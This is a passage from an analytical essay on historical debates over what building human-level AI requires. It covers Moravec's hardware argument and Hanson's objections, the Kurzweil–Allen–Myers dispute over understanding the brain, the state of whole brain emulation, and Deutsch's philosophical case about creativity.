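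Speed also changed how people wrote programs. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, good programs for reading print used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones eventually learned everything from data. Moravec attributed this to faster machines running programs that weigh many more hypotheses and have many more parameters, which learning adjusts better than overburdened programmers can. Here, more computing did replace human analysis, since programmers no longer had to work out what distinguishes one letter from another, and nobody first had to explain how people read.

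The timing fits Moravec's claim, but new data and methods arrived along with the faster computers. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, required fast hardware, hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, and a statistical method that could learn from them.

### Whose computer, and which problems?

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any AI researcher could use. If it depends on the typical computer, then dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should have sped AI up, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would recommend this. If it depends on the fastest computer, Moravec had to show that its speed had also stayed near 1 MIPS. Hanson thought that some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer,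 before 1990.

Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer and that the Connection Machine had disappointed its users. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while the workstation on his desk gave 20. He agreed that pooling all AI equipment at 1% of the sites would have multiplied the computing power of each of those sites by 100, equivalent to about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%.

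Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic the plan would still be an improvement, because a tenth of the funding shared among a hundredth of the researchers gives each of them ten times as much. Moravec then conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous power, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He maintained only that computing power was the main limit under the conditions of the time, which is a more modest and more plausible claim than his historical account suggests.

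Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress in them was limited by computer speed. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knows. If they were right, faster computers would not bring the same progress on those problems.

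Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, called speed "just one necessary condition" and the proper structure of the machine another. His example was the Fifth Generation project, which had stressed how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and had produced little.

Moravec answered that the researchers who chose those problems had made a "giant mistake" by studying only conscious thought. He argued that most human competence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that bigger AI systems would require much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

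This concedes much of Hanson's point, because a faster processor does not collect data. Moravec had a stronger case about the senses, because a slow machine can't keep up with sensory data however much its programmer knows. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he granted that the idea that the hardware is sufficient and the concepts are missing "can seem plausible for reasoning", but called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

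### A thousand researchers, or ten

Moravec then built a small model of the trade-off between people and machines. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The computing power a given sum buys doubles every year. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase that takes about twenty doublings. A thousand researchers with a workstation each cost $200 million a year and reach full AI in year 20.

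He asked what would happen if the funders dismissed some of the researchers and spent the money on computers for the rest. He gave those who remained 2, 8 and about 100 times the computing, but a constant budget would give them more. Each dismissal frees $200,000, for the salary and the workstation, and Moravec's multiples put only the workstation money to use. If one researcher in k remains, a constant budget buys each of them 2k − 1 times the original computing:

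| Researchers kept | Computing for each, Moravec | Computing for each, constant budget | Full AI, Moravec | Full AI, constant budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 1× | year 20 | year 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 3× | year 19 | year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8× | 15× | year 17 | year 16.1 |
| 10 | about 100× | 199× | year 14 | year 12.4 |

The corrected dates are year 20 minus the number of doublings that the extra money buys. The error does little harm, because 2k − 1 is always less than twice k, and a factor of two is worth only one year. (Moravec's year 14 is 13.4 rounded up.)

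All the dates assume that the remaining researchers make every necessary discovery in time. But Moravec thought the last group, of ten people, could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He therefore recognized a second limit on progress, the number of experiments that people can run, but his model does not include it.

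In reply, Hanson asked for the number of trials AI would take, the cost of each, and a production function, which here means a formula for the rate of successful trials given the computing power and the number of researchers. One could use these to work out the best research plan, whereas the model alone can lead to absurd plans. Hanson noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

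A made-up formula shows how much depends on the missing function. Suppose that the rate of successful trials is proportional to

C^a × R^b

where C is the computing power each researcher has and R is the number of researchers. Keeping 125 researchers out of 1,000 and giving each of them 15 times the computing multiplies the rate by 15^a × (1/8)^b. If a and b are both ½, research goes about 1.4 times as fast. If a is ¼ and b is ¾, it slows to about 0.4 times the old rate. Moravec's thesis amounts to saying that a is large compared with b, but neither he nor Hanson had measured them. Economists tried to do so later.

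### When the hardware arrived

The best-known forecast of the singularity also relied on hardware. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast he based "largely" on the steady improvement of computers. But he expected the software to take many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not estimate how long this delay would be.

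Vinge also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which might leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge thought the singularity might never come if the minority was right.

Moravec's 1998 forecast was more exact. He expected a home computer costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ operations a second) before 2030. Katja Grace's price estimates in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (2015) can be used to check this. She put the price of computing at about $3 for a billion floating-point operations a second, and found that it fell tenfold roughly every four years. At that price, 10¹⁴ operations a second cost $300,000 in 2015. A 300-fold fall to $1,000 would take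 about ten years at that rate, which gives a date of 2025.

Instructions and floating-point operations are different units. Grace's conversion makes 100 million MIPS equal to about 3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations a second, which moves the date to 2023. Both dates are extrapolated from 2015 prices, but they suggest that Moravec was about right on hardware, which is impressive for a forecast made 25 years ahead. By 2009 he had become less confident and thought that home computers would need another 20 or 30 years.

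The claim that computing power matters most faced a harder test once the hardware arrived. AI Impacts, for which Grace wrote, reasons that if hardware matters much more than software, human-level AI should appear at about the same time as human-level hardware. Grace calculated that Moravec's 100 million MIPS already cost about $3 an hour in 2015, far less than most skilled people earn. If his estimate, her conversion and her prices were right, and hardware mattered a lot more than software, then "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no such revolution in 2015, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong.

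A defender of the hardware claim can reject Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. The other estimates Grace lists run from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second, and the higher ones put off the test for decades. But this makes the claim much harder to refute, and it means Moravec's figure can no longer be used for its original purpose of predicting when intelligent machines would be affordable.

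Cheap hardware did become useful for AI. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run language models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that makers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

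These models run on one card, but their makers trained them on much larger machines. Moravec expected this. He wrote that big factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from large sets of examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheap machines. His figure of 10¹⁴ describes only the cheap machine. It doesn't include the computing needed to find the program, which can't be estimated from the retina or the price of a home computer.

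Moravec's 1976 argument has held up best on that separate quantity. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes an AI researcher who spent months at Oxford designing vision systems by hand, building his own ideas about images into their structure. In early 2021 a simple system beat his work because its makers had trained it with vastly more compute. He then found that Moravec had made the case for raw power in 1976. This is only one anecdote, but it is the kind of result that Moravec's comparison with flight would lead us to expect.

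His forecasts for robots have been less accurate. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected computer power to grow a thousandfold within a decade and make possible robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. In 1998 he said that robots had not yet reached the level of a lizard, and moved the date to 2010. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Hand-eye coordination has proved harder than chess, as he expected. But by his estimate, a $1,000 computer of the mid-2020s has enough power for everything a human brain does, including hand-eye coordination, and nobody has yet written or trained a program that gives a robot those abilities.

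## Whether the brain must be understood first (2005 onward)

Moravec expected people to find the programs for intelligent machines by trial and error. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and many essays, Ray Kurzweil argued that neuroscientists would work out the brain's methods and that engineers would then build them into machines. He therefore agreed with his critics that hardware was not enough and that studying the brain would help, and disagreed with them mostly about how hard the brain would be to understand.

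### Kurzweil's plan

In an earlier essay on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, and expected the software to take until about 2030. He thought machine intelligence would come to dominate human intelligence perhaps in 2040 or 2050.

To get the software for human intelligence, Kurzweil wanted researchers to study the brain's several hundred regions and extract the methods of each one. Once engineers knew what a cluster of neurons computes, they could write an equivalent algorithm instead of copying every neuron. Such an algorithm often needs much less computing. Moravec had assumed the same reduction when he allowed the retina only 100 instructions per detection. Kurzweil did not think programmers could enter human intelligence piece by piece, as they do in an expert system. He also did not think an evolutionary algorithm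 could produce it unaided, because such a search gets stuck at designs that no small change improves.

This looks like the theory requirement with an optimistic schedule, but Kurzweil later stated it more weakly. In a 2011 reply to Paul Allen, quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he said he was looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI", and that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. On that view, neuroscience speeds up AI research, which could continue without it.

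### Three slow routes and a brake

Kurzweil was answering *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not around 2045. Kurzweil relied on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves objected that this was only an extrapolation from the past, and that such laws "will work until they don't".

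Allen and Greaves expected the first of their three routes to the software, understanding the brain, to be slow because scientific progress is irregular. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that conceptual breakthroughs arrive unpredictably and sometimes make researchers reconsider what they thought they had settled. According to AI Impacts' outline, their examples include the discovery of long-term potentiation (a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons) and of neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to reorganise itself).

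Duplicating a brain would require knowledge of its parts, and they did not see that knowledge growing exponentially either. They judged that AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and was not improving exponentially.

They expected a "complexity brake" to slow all of this work, because researchers who go deeper into a natural system need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their application of this to the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so each advance leaves more to explain than people had thought.

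How much delay this implies depends on numbers that Allen and Greaves did not give. A blog post of the previous year, *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), made a similar point with purely illustrative figures: in some technologies, each 1% improvement might be ten times as hard as the last. The writer contrasted this with the human genome project, where the last tenth of the work was about as hard as the first. Suppose that neuroscience is like the harder case, and that researchers' tools double in power every year. A tenfold gain in power takes

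log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years

so one advance arrives about every 3.3 years, indefinitely. A brake of this strength cancels the acceleration but leaves steady progress. If understanding the brain takes ten more such advances, the work takes 33 years, and if it takes fifty, the work takes 166. The complexity brake is therefore a good reason to doubt that understanding will accelerate along with computers. It does not rule out 2045, because nobody knew how many advances were left.

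### A recipe of 25 million bytes

Kurzweil defended his law by comparing it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He thought the overall trend in technology was likewise predictable, even though individual inventions were not. For example, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved to another technology and computing kept improving.

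That reply concerns hardware. About the brain, he argued that its design is much simpler than it looks. By his account, Allen had claimed that every structure and every neural circuit is unique. Kurzweil called this impossible, because such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes (groups of eight binary digits) to specify, and the genome has no room for them. The calculation goes like this:

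1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two binary digits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion digits, or about 800 million bytes in Kurzweil's rounding.
2. Much of this is repetition. One sequence recurs hundreds of thousands of times. Compression that loses nothing reduces the total to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of what remains concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

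Kurzweil's figures varied. His essay for Edge put the whole genome at 23 million bytes, and his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* gave a range of 30 to 100 million. These differences are small compared with the amount of data needed to describe the brain's wiring. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Recording which of 100 billion neurons each one leads to takes about 37 bits, or 4.6 bytes, so a full list would take up some 460 trillion bytes, about 18 million times the length of the 25-million-byte recipe.

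He attributed the gap to repetition and self-organisation. The cerebellum, which helps people learn skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. He believed the cortex also repeats a pattern-recognising module, about a billion times. The genome lays down the connections partly at random, and experience then organises them.

The biologist PZ Myers thought this misrepresented what a genome is. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he wrote that the genome is the data and development is the program. Cells respond to one another and to their surroundings as the brain grows, and the result depends on that history. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's calculation would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not work out what RHEB does from its sequence, so they had to alter one protein at a time and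 measure the effect on others. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) added that counting the transistors in an Intel chip does not reveal how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it.

*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* argues that the genome cannot limit how complex the brain becomes, because there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language.

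In partial reply, Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a great deal of information, but pointed out that AI systems can learn too. A machine with a short inborn design could acquire the rest through education, as Turing had proposed for his child machine. The environment's contribution is therefore a weak objection to the claim that the inborn design is short.

Myers's point about proteins is a stronger objection because it concerns the chemistry that carries out the genome's instructions. In an embryo, that chemistry works without anyone having to understand the instructions. A programmer would have to simulate it, which would take knowledge that biologists do not have and an enormous amount of computing, or find a different short program that does the same job.

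A short program can be very hard to find. An encryption key of 256 binary digits fits into 32 bytes, but there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many for anyone to try. A program of 25 million bytes has 200 million binary digits, and the number of possible programs of that length has 60 million digits. At Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could type the right one in about nine years if they knew what to type. Kurzweil's argument puts a limit on the time needed to type the program, but not on the time needed to discover it, which was what worried Allen and Greaves.

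Still, the argument removes one reason for pessimism, because the inborn design of a brain is probably short enough for people to write. It also supports Turing's plan better than Kurzweil's own, since builders could look for a good learning program without studying hundreds of brain regions.

Kurzweil made the repetition in the cortex sound more certain than it was. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, reported that after almost four decades there was no consensus on whether the cortex repeats a single "canonical" circuit. Myers accepted that the cortex has broad arrays of similar elements, but argued that the differences between individual neurons matter and that the genome does not specify them.

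Myers's list of obstacles included predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence, which he called an essential first step that nobody had solved. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins, using an approach that neither man had described. It learned from structures that biologists had already measured, without relying on a full theory of how proteins fold. Predicting everything a protein does remains much harder.

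### The neural code

Another reason to doubt Kurzweil's timetable, according to the science writer John Horgan, is that nobody knows how the brain encodes information. Horgan (2008), in *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem*, called the missing piece a "neural code", a set of rules that turns the electrical pulses of brain cells into perceptions, memories and decisions. He was cautiously optimistic at the time. Electrodes could exchange signals with thousands of neurons at once, and he expected scientists to crack the code within a few decades. He did not expect this to settle what consciousness is, but he thought people would accept a theory that let them predict and heal the mind.

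Horgan was much more sceptical about artificial brains in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*. Enthusiasts often count one operation each time a pulse crosses a connection between neurons, which gives at least 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain. They then note that computers will soon be that fast. Horgan objected that the brain may also process information at levels above and below the single neuron, and that it may use many codes, which may change with experience.

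He illustrated this with two supercomputer simulations. Dharmendra Modha of IBM had built a "cat brain" with about as many neurons as a cat has. Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Lausanne simulated neurons in much more detail, and Markram dismissed Modha's model as less complex than an ant's brain. Neither model took in sensory information or controlled a body, and their activity resembled that of a brain asleep or in an epileptic seizure. Horgan compared them to the aeroplanes that some Melanesian islanders made from palm fronds after the Second World War, which had the right parts but could not fly.

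Horgan's argument combines two difficulties. The first is that the brain's code is unknown. Anyone who wants to read a memory from a recording of the brain needs the code, but someone who only wants to run a copy may not, because if every model neuron responds as the original would, the copy will use whatever code the brain uses. The second is that neuroscientists do not know what a simulation should include and what it can leave out. This does threaten copying, because a copy must reproduce every detail that matters.

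Neither difficulty affects a machine that uses different methods from the brain's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains, despite shared terms such as "neural network".

### Birds and aeroplanes

Both sides have used flight as an analogy. Moravec pointed to inventors who needed strong engines before they could learn much about lift. In the passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight in varying conditions, because the programmer would also need to know how all the parts work together.

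This is right about simulating a bird, but people who wanted to fly did not have to simulate one. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* describes how the many attempts to build ornithopters, aircraft that flap their wings, generally failed. Muscles pull, whereas an engine turns a shaft, and a mechanism to convert turning into pulling would probably be too heavy. Birds also use many muscles to move their wings in complicated ways. The Wright brothers, who flew in 1903, used fixed wings and propellers. They needed some knowledge of wings, which they got by measuring the lift of small models in a wind tunnel, but they had no complete mathematical theory of lift.

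Bird flight was still puzzling about eighty years after people began flying aeroplanes. The National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* recounts how, in the early 1980s, a doctoral student named Spedding trained pigeons to fly through clouds of bubbles in a darkened room and photographed their wakes. The air swirled in ways that conventional aerodynamic theory did not predict.

The history of flight therefore counts against the claim that builders must understand the natural example first. It also counts against the idea that power alone is enough, since the Wrights' measurements gave them a kind of understanding of wings, though not of birds. The analogy may still mislead, because anyone can see whether an aeroplane stays up, but it is much harder to see what a half-finished mind lacks.

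### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer, appeals most to people who expect theories of the brain to develop slowly. Robin Hanson explained this in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* ("ems" are emulated minds), after Kurzweil had denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding how it processes information. Kurzweil could reject this approach because he expected rapid progress in understanding how the brain is organised. Hanson judged from the rate of progress so far that such understanding was a long way off, so copying seemed more likely to come first. He thought a copy could ignore most of the brain's chemistry, because the brain is a robust system for processing signals.

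*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was not there.

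To make an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then preserve the brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Finally, programmers give each neuron a mathematical model and run all the models together.

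A simple version of that last step shows what the map leaves out. In one common kind of model, each neuron has a voltage V that changes at every moment according to

V(new) = V(old) − leak + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is 1 if the first input neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is the strength of its connection, which is negative if that neuron inhibits this one. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. The connectome shows which neurons appear in the sum, but the leak, the threshold and the strengths must come from other data. Even if the modeller needed only the sign of each connection, a neuron with ten inputs would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. Chemical markers would settle many of these questions, but electron microscopes detect very little of the chemistry.

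Modellers can adjust the missing numbers until the model matches recordings. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that wiring and activity data from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and that more than one set of numbers often fits the same recordings. In those cases, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. So Cannon was too optimistic in thinking that scanning makes understanding unnecessary, although researchers can measure how strongly one neuron excites another without explaining what thinking is.

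### From the worm to the mouse

The worm *C. elegans* is the oldest test of how far a wiring map goes. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. The maps and models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe are these:

| Animal | Wiring map | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Complete since 1986; about ten complete datasets | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body and environment |
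| Fruit fly | Whole female brain in 2024; male brain and nerve cord in 2025 | Predict neural responses, and what circuits do in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged; tracing and correction continue | Predict activity in a circuit that controls the eyes; reproduce swimming responses to moving scenery |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex: about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections | Represent pieces of cortex in detail, with wiring that algorithms partly infer |
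| Human | 1 mm³ of cortex: about 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked | Test whether computers can run a simulation of that size |

The MICrONS project published the mouse data in 2025. The cube is 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain.

The worm's wiring was mapped decades ago, but the map has not been enough to emulate the animal. The best models reproduce particular behaviours and fall well short of reproducing its behaviour in general. Researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge. They scored existing models of all five species on ten dimensions, such as accuracy of wiring and ability to learn, and none scored highly on all of them.

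Research on the fly is more encouraging for copying brains. Soon after the fly's wiring diagram appeared, models of the entire brain made successful predictions, even though they simplified the neurons and omitted many details. A wiring diagram evidently contains much information about function, at least for feeding and grooming. It is unclear how far this extends to behaviour that depends on learning or chemical signals, because most models leave these out.

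Progress on the worm may also have been slow because the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A field that small might move slowly even if the problem were not especially complex, so slow progress on the worm is weak evidence for the complexity brake.

The tools have improved at roughly the pace Kurzweil expected. The amount of data researchers can record from neurons at one time has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, reconstructing a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. That agrees with the low end of a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. Schons's *Building Brains on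 a Computer* cites the estimate as $200 to 300 million for the images and another $7 to 21 billion for people to check the tracing.

Understanding has not grown at the same rate, as Allen and Greaves predicted. Researchers still do not know which biological details an emulation needs. The candidates include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, and chemical signals that act across many neurons at once. Horgan complained about this uncertainty, and scientists will probably have to resolve it through experiments on small animals.

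Hardware is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. By the report's estimates, one simulated neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP a second, and the whole brain needs about 10¹⁴, which single chips already reach. The model also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and a leading chip has 0.288 terabytes, so it would have to run on several chips with fast links between them. More money would help engineers solve that problem, but more chips would not supply the missing data on how strongly neurons connect.

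Moravec assumed efficient programs for whole groups of neurons when he estimated 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. Copying the neurons individually takes roughly 300 to 4,000 times as much computing, if one instruction counts as one FLOP. These figures suggest that a thousandfold increase in computing can replace knowledge of what brain circuits do, but only for someone who already knows how their cells behave.

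Kurzweil's date of 2030 for the software now looks too early for a human emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists expect one eventually, but probably not for a few decades. Paul Allen founded the institute, and one of its researchers is an author of the 2025 report.

People who follow the field have also begun to ask whether advanced AI might come before brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers whether emulations could arrive in time to reduce the risks of building superintelligent AI, a question that assumes such AI might come first. AI already does much of the work of mapping brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest tracing software makes at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds as earlier methods, so checking the tracing of a cubic millimetre of mammalian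 brain now costs about as much as photographing it.

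## Whether philosophy must first explain creativity and consciousness (2010 onward)

Kurzweil and Allen disagreed about how fast neuroscience would explain the brain, but neither looked to philosophy for the answer. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, called the development of AGI "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology" in *Creative Blocks*, an essay for the magazine Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form.

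Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean an artificial person, so a program that lacked even one mental ability characteristic of people would not qualify. By that standard, he saw no progress in the field's first sixty years. He wrote in 2012 that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

### Deutsch's argument

His case comes down to six claims:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes.
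2. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does, and AGI is possible.
3. People differ from other animals and from existing programs because they can create new explanations.
4. They do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. They do not derive explanations from observations, rewards or punishments.
5. Nobody can program this ability without knowing what it consists of, and nobody yet knows that in enough detail.
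6. Finding out is a job for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

If all six are true, philosophers must make progress before anyone can build an AGI.

Deutsch told the podcaster Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that he had proved the universality of computers on the assumption that quantum theory is true. He uses this result against the philosopher John Searle, who thought that comparing the mind to a computer was no better than earlier comparisons to steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch answers that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics.

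But universality also offers a way to build a creative machine without first explaining creativity. If a computer can emulate any physical object, it can emulate a brain neuron by neuron, and the copy should create explanations even if nobody has worked out how people do it. Its builders would need to know a great deal about neurons but no epistemology. The doubtful part of Deutsch's case is therefore his claim that people cannot build an ability they cannot describe. This is true of a programmer who writes every rule by hand, but it may be false of someone who copies a brain or sets up a process of learning or selection and lets it run.

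Deutsch thinks little is missing. Humans create explanations and apes do not, so he reasons that the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that only one idea is missing, although it would have to be one of the best ever. This resembles Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome and has the same weakness, since a design can be short and still be very hard to find. Also, if creativity depends on kinds of memory, perception and learning that apes already have, the DNA differences account for only the last part of a much larger design.

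### Where new ideas come from

Deutsch takes his account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are guesses. In this view, observations can show that a guess is wrong, but they are not where the guess comes from. Deutsch illustrates this in the Aeon essay with the calendar. The thousands of dates he had seen all began with 19, until they started to begin with 20. He expected the change because he knew what the numbers in a date mean.

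The example works only against a learner with very little data. A purely statistical learner could predict that 2000 would follow 1999 if its data also included the change from 1899 to 1900, or an arithmetic textbook.

He has a better argument about the source of hypotheses. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, a chapter of the 2019 book *Possible Minds*, describes someone who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. Anyone who wants to copy this has to guess what it is for. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is not enough, because it can only adjust or choose among guesses that the learner already has. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

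P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the watcher has thought of two explanations: the man is decorating the wood (70%) or sharpening his stone (30%). The man then puts kindling in the groove, which would be odd in either case. Say this has a probability of 1% if he is decorating and 2% if he is sharpening. The ratio between the two explanations is now 0.7 × 0.01 to 0.3 × 0.02, so their probabilities are 54% and 46%. The watcher has become less certain, but the idea that the man is making a fire still has zero probability, because it started at zero and multiplication can't change that.

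One reply is to put every possible guess on the list at the start. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every program that could have produced its data. A program of L binary digits gets a starting weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. No computable hypothesis is missing, but the list is far too long to use. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, the length of a dozen letters of text. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would need 40,000 years to try them all. Deutsch is right that updating alone does not explain how people find good guesses quickly. But the missing piece in Solomonoff's learner is an efficient way to search, and engineers might find one without first settling the theory of knowledge.

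Deutsch also argues that science seeks theories with explanatory power, not the most probable ones. *The worldview of David Deutsch* quotes him pointing out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they give people some understanding of the world, which is better than nothing. That is a reasonable objection to judging theories by their probability. But it does not show that a machine which learns by adjusting probabilities could never come to use such theories, just as the chemistry of neurons does not show that people can't.

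Deutsch accepts that thinking is a search through a space of ideas too large for anyone to exhaust, but says the search has no fixed goal. In his view, every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design has come from more narrowly restricting the search to moves that are likely to win. A person can instead choose to lose, play for the most interesting position or invent a new game. Deutsch infers that builders of an AGI will have to give up the usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

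This last step doesn't follow, because a process can select for one thing and produce a system that pursues many others. The best example is Deutsch's own.

### Evolution managed without a theory

Natural selection produced creative minds without a theory of creativity. Chalmers used this to argue that human-level AI is possible. He reasoned that if evolution could produce such minds without forethought, people should in principle be able to do so much faster by using their intelligence.

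Deutsch has stressed that evolution and human thought proceed differently. Evolution could turn limbs into a pterodactyl's wings only through small changes, each of which left a living animal. It could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because they strike too rarely to exert any selective pressure. People can get from one idea to a distant one in a single step, because they can criticise a bad aeroplane design without building it and watching it crash. This may be true, but it limits only what evolution can produce directly, since evolution also produced the brains that make these leaps.

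In the Aeon essay, Deutsch also objected to using evolutionary algorithms, which copy natural selection inside a computer, to breed a program that passes Turing's test. He argued that the judges must be able to think, so nobody could automate the judging without already having an AGI. But natural selection needed no such judge, only an environment in which a little more intelligence left more descendants. When Deutsch later considered evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world, he raised moral objections but did not say it would fail. He said that nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, or how to stop the population from settling into a static culture.

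His account of how creativity evolved weakens his case further. He argues that if early humans had benefited from innovation, they would have made rapid progress as soon as they could think. But their technology barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years, so in a typical generation nobody gained anything from being able to innovate. He concludes that selection favoured creativity because it helped people to copy one another. People cannot make sense of complex behaviour without guessing its purpose, so good imitators had to be good at guessing explanations. People used the same ability to invent things only much later.

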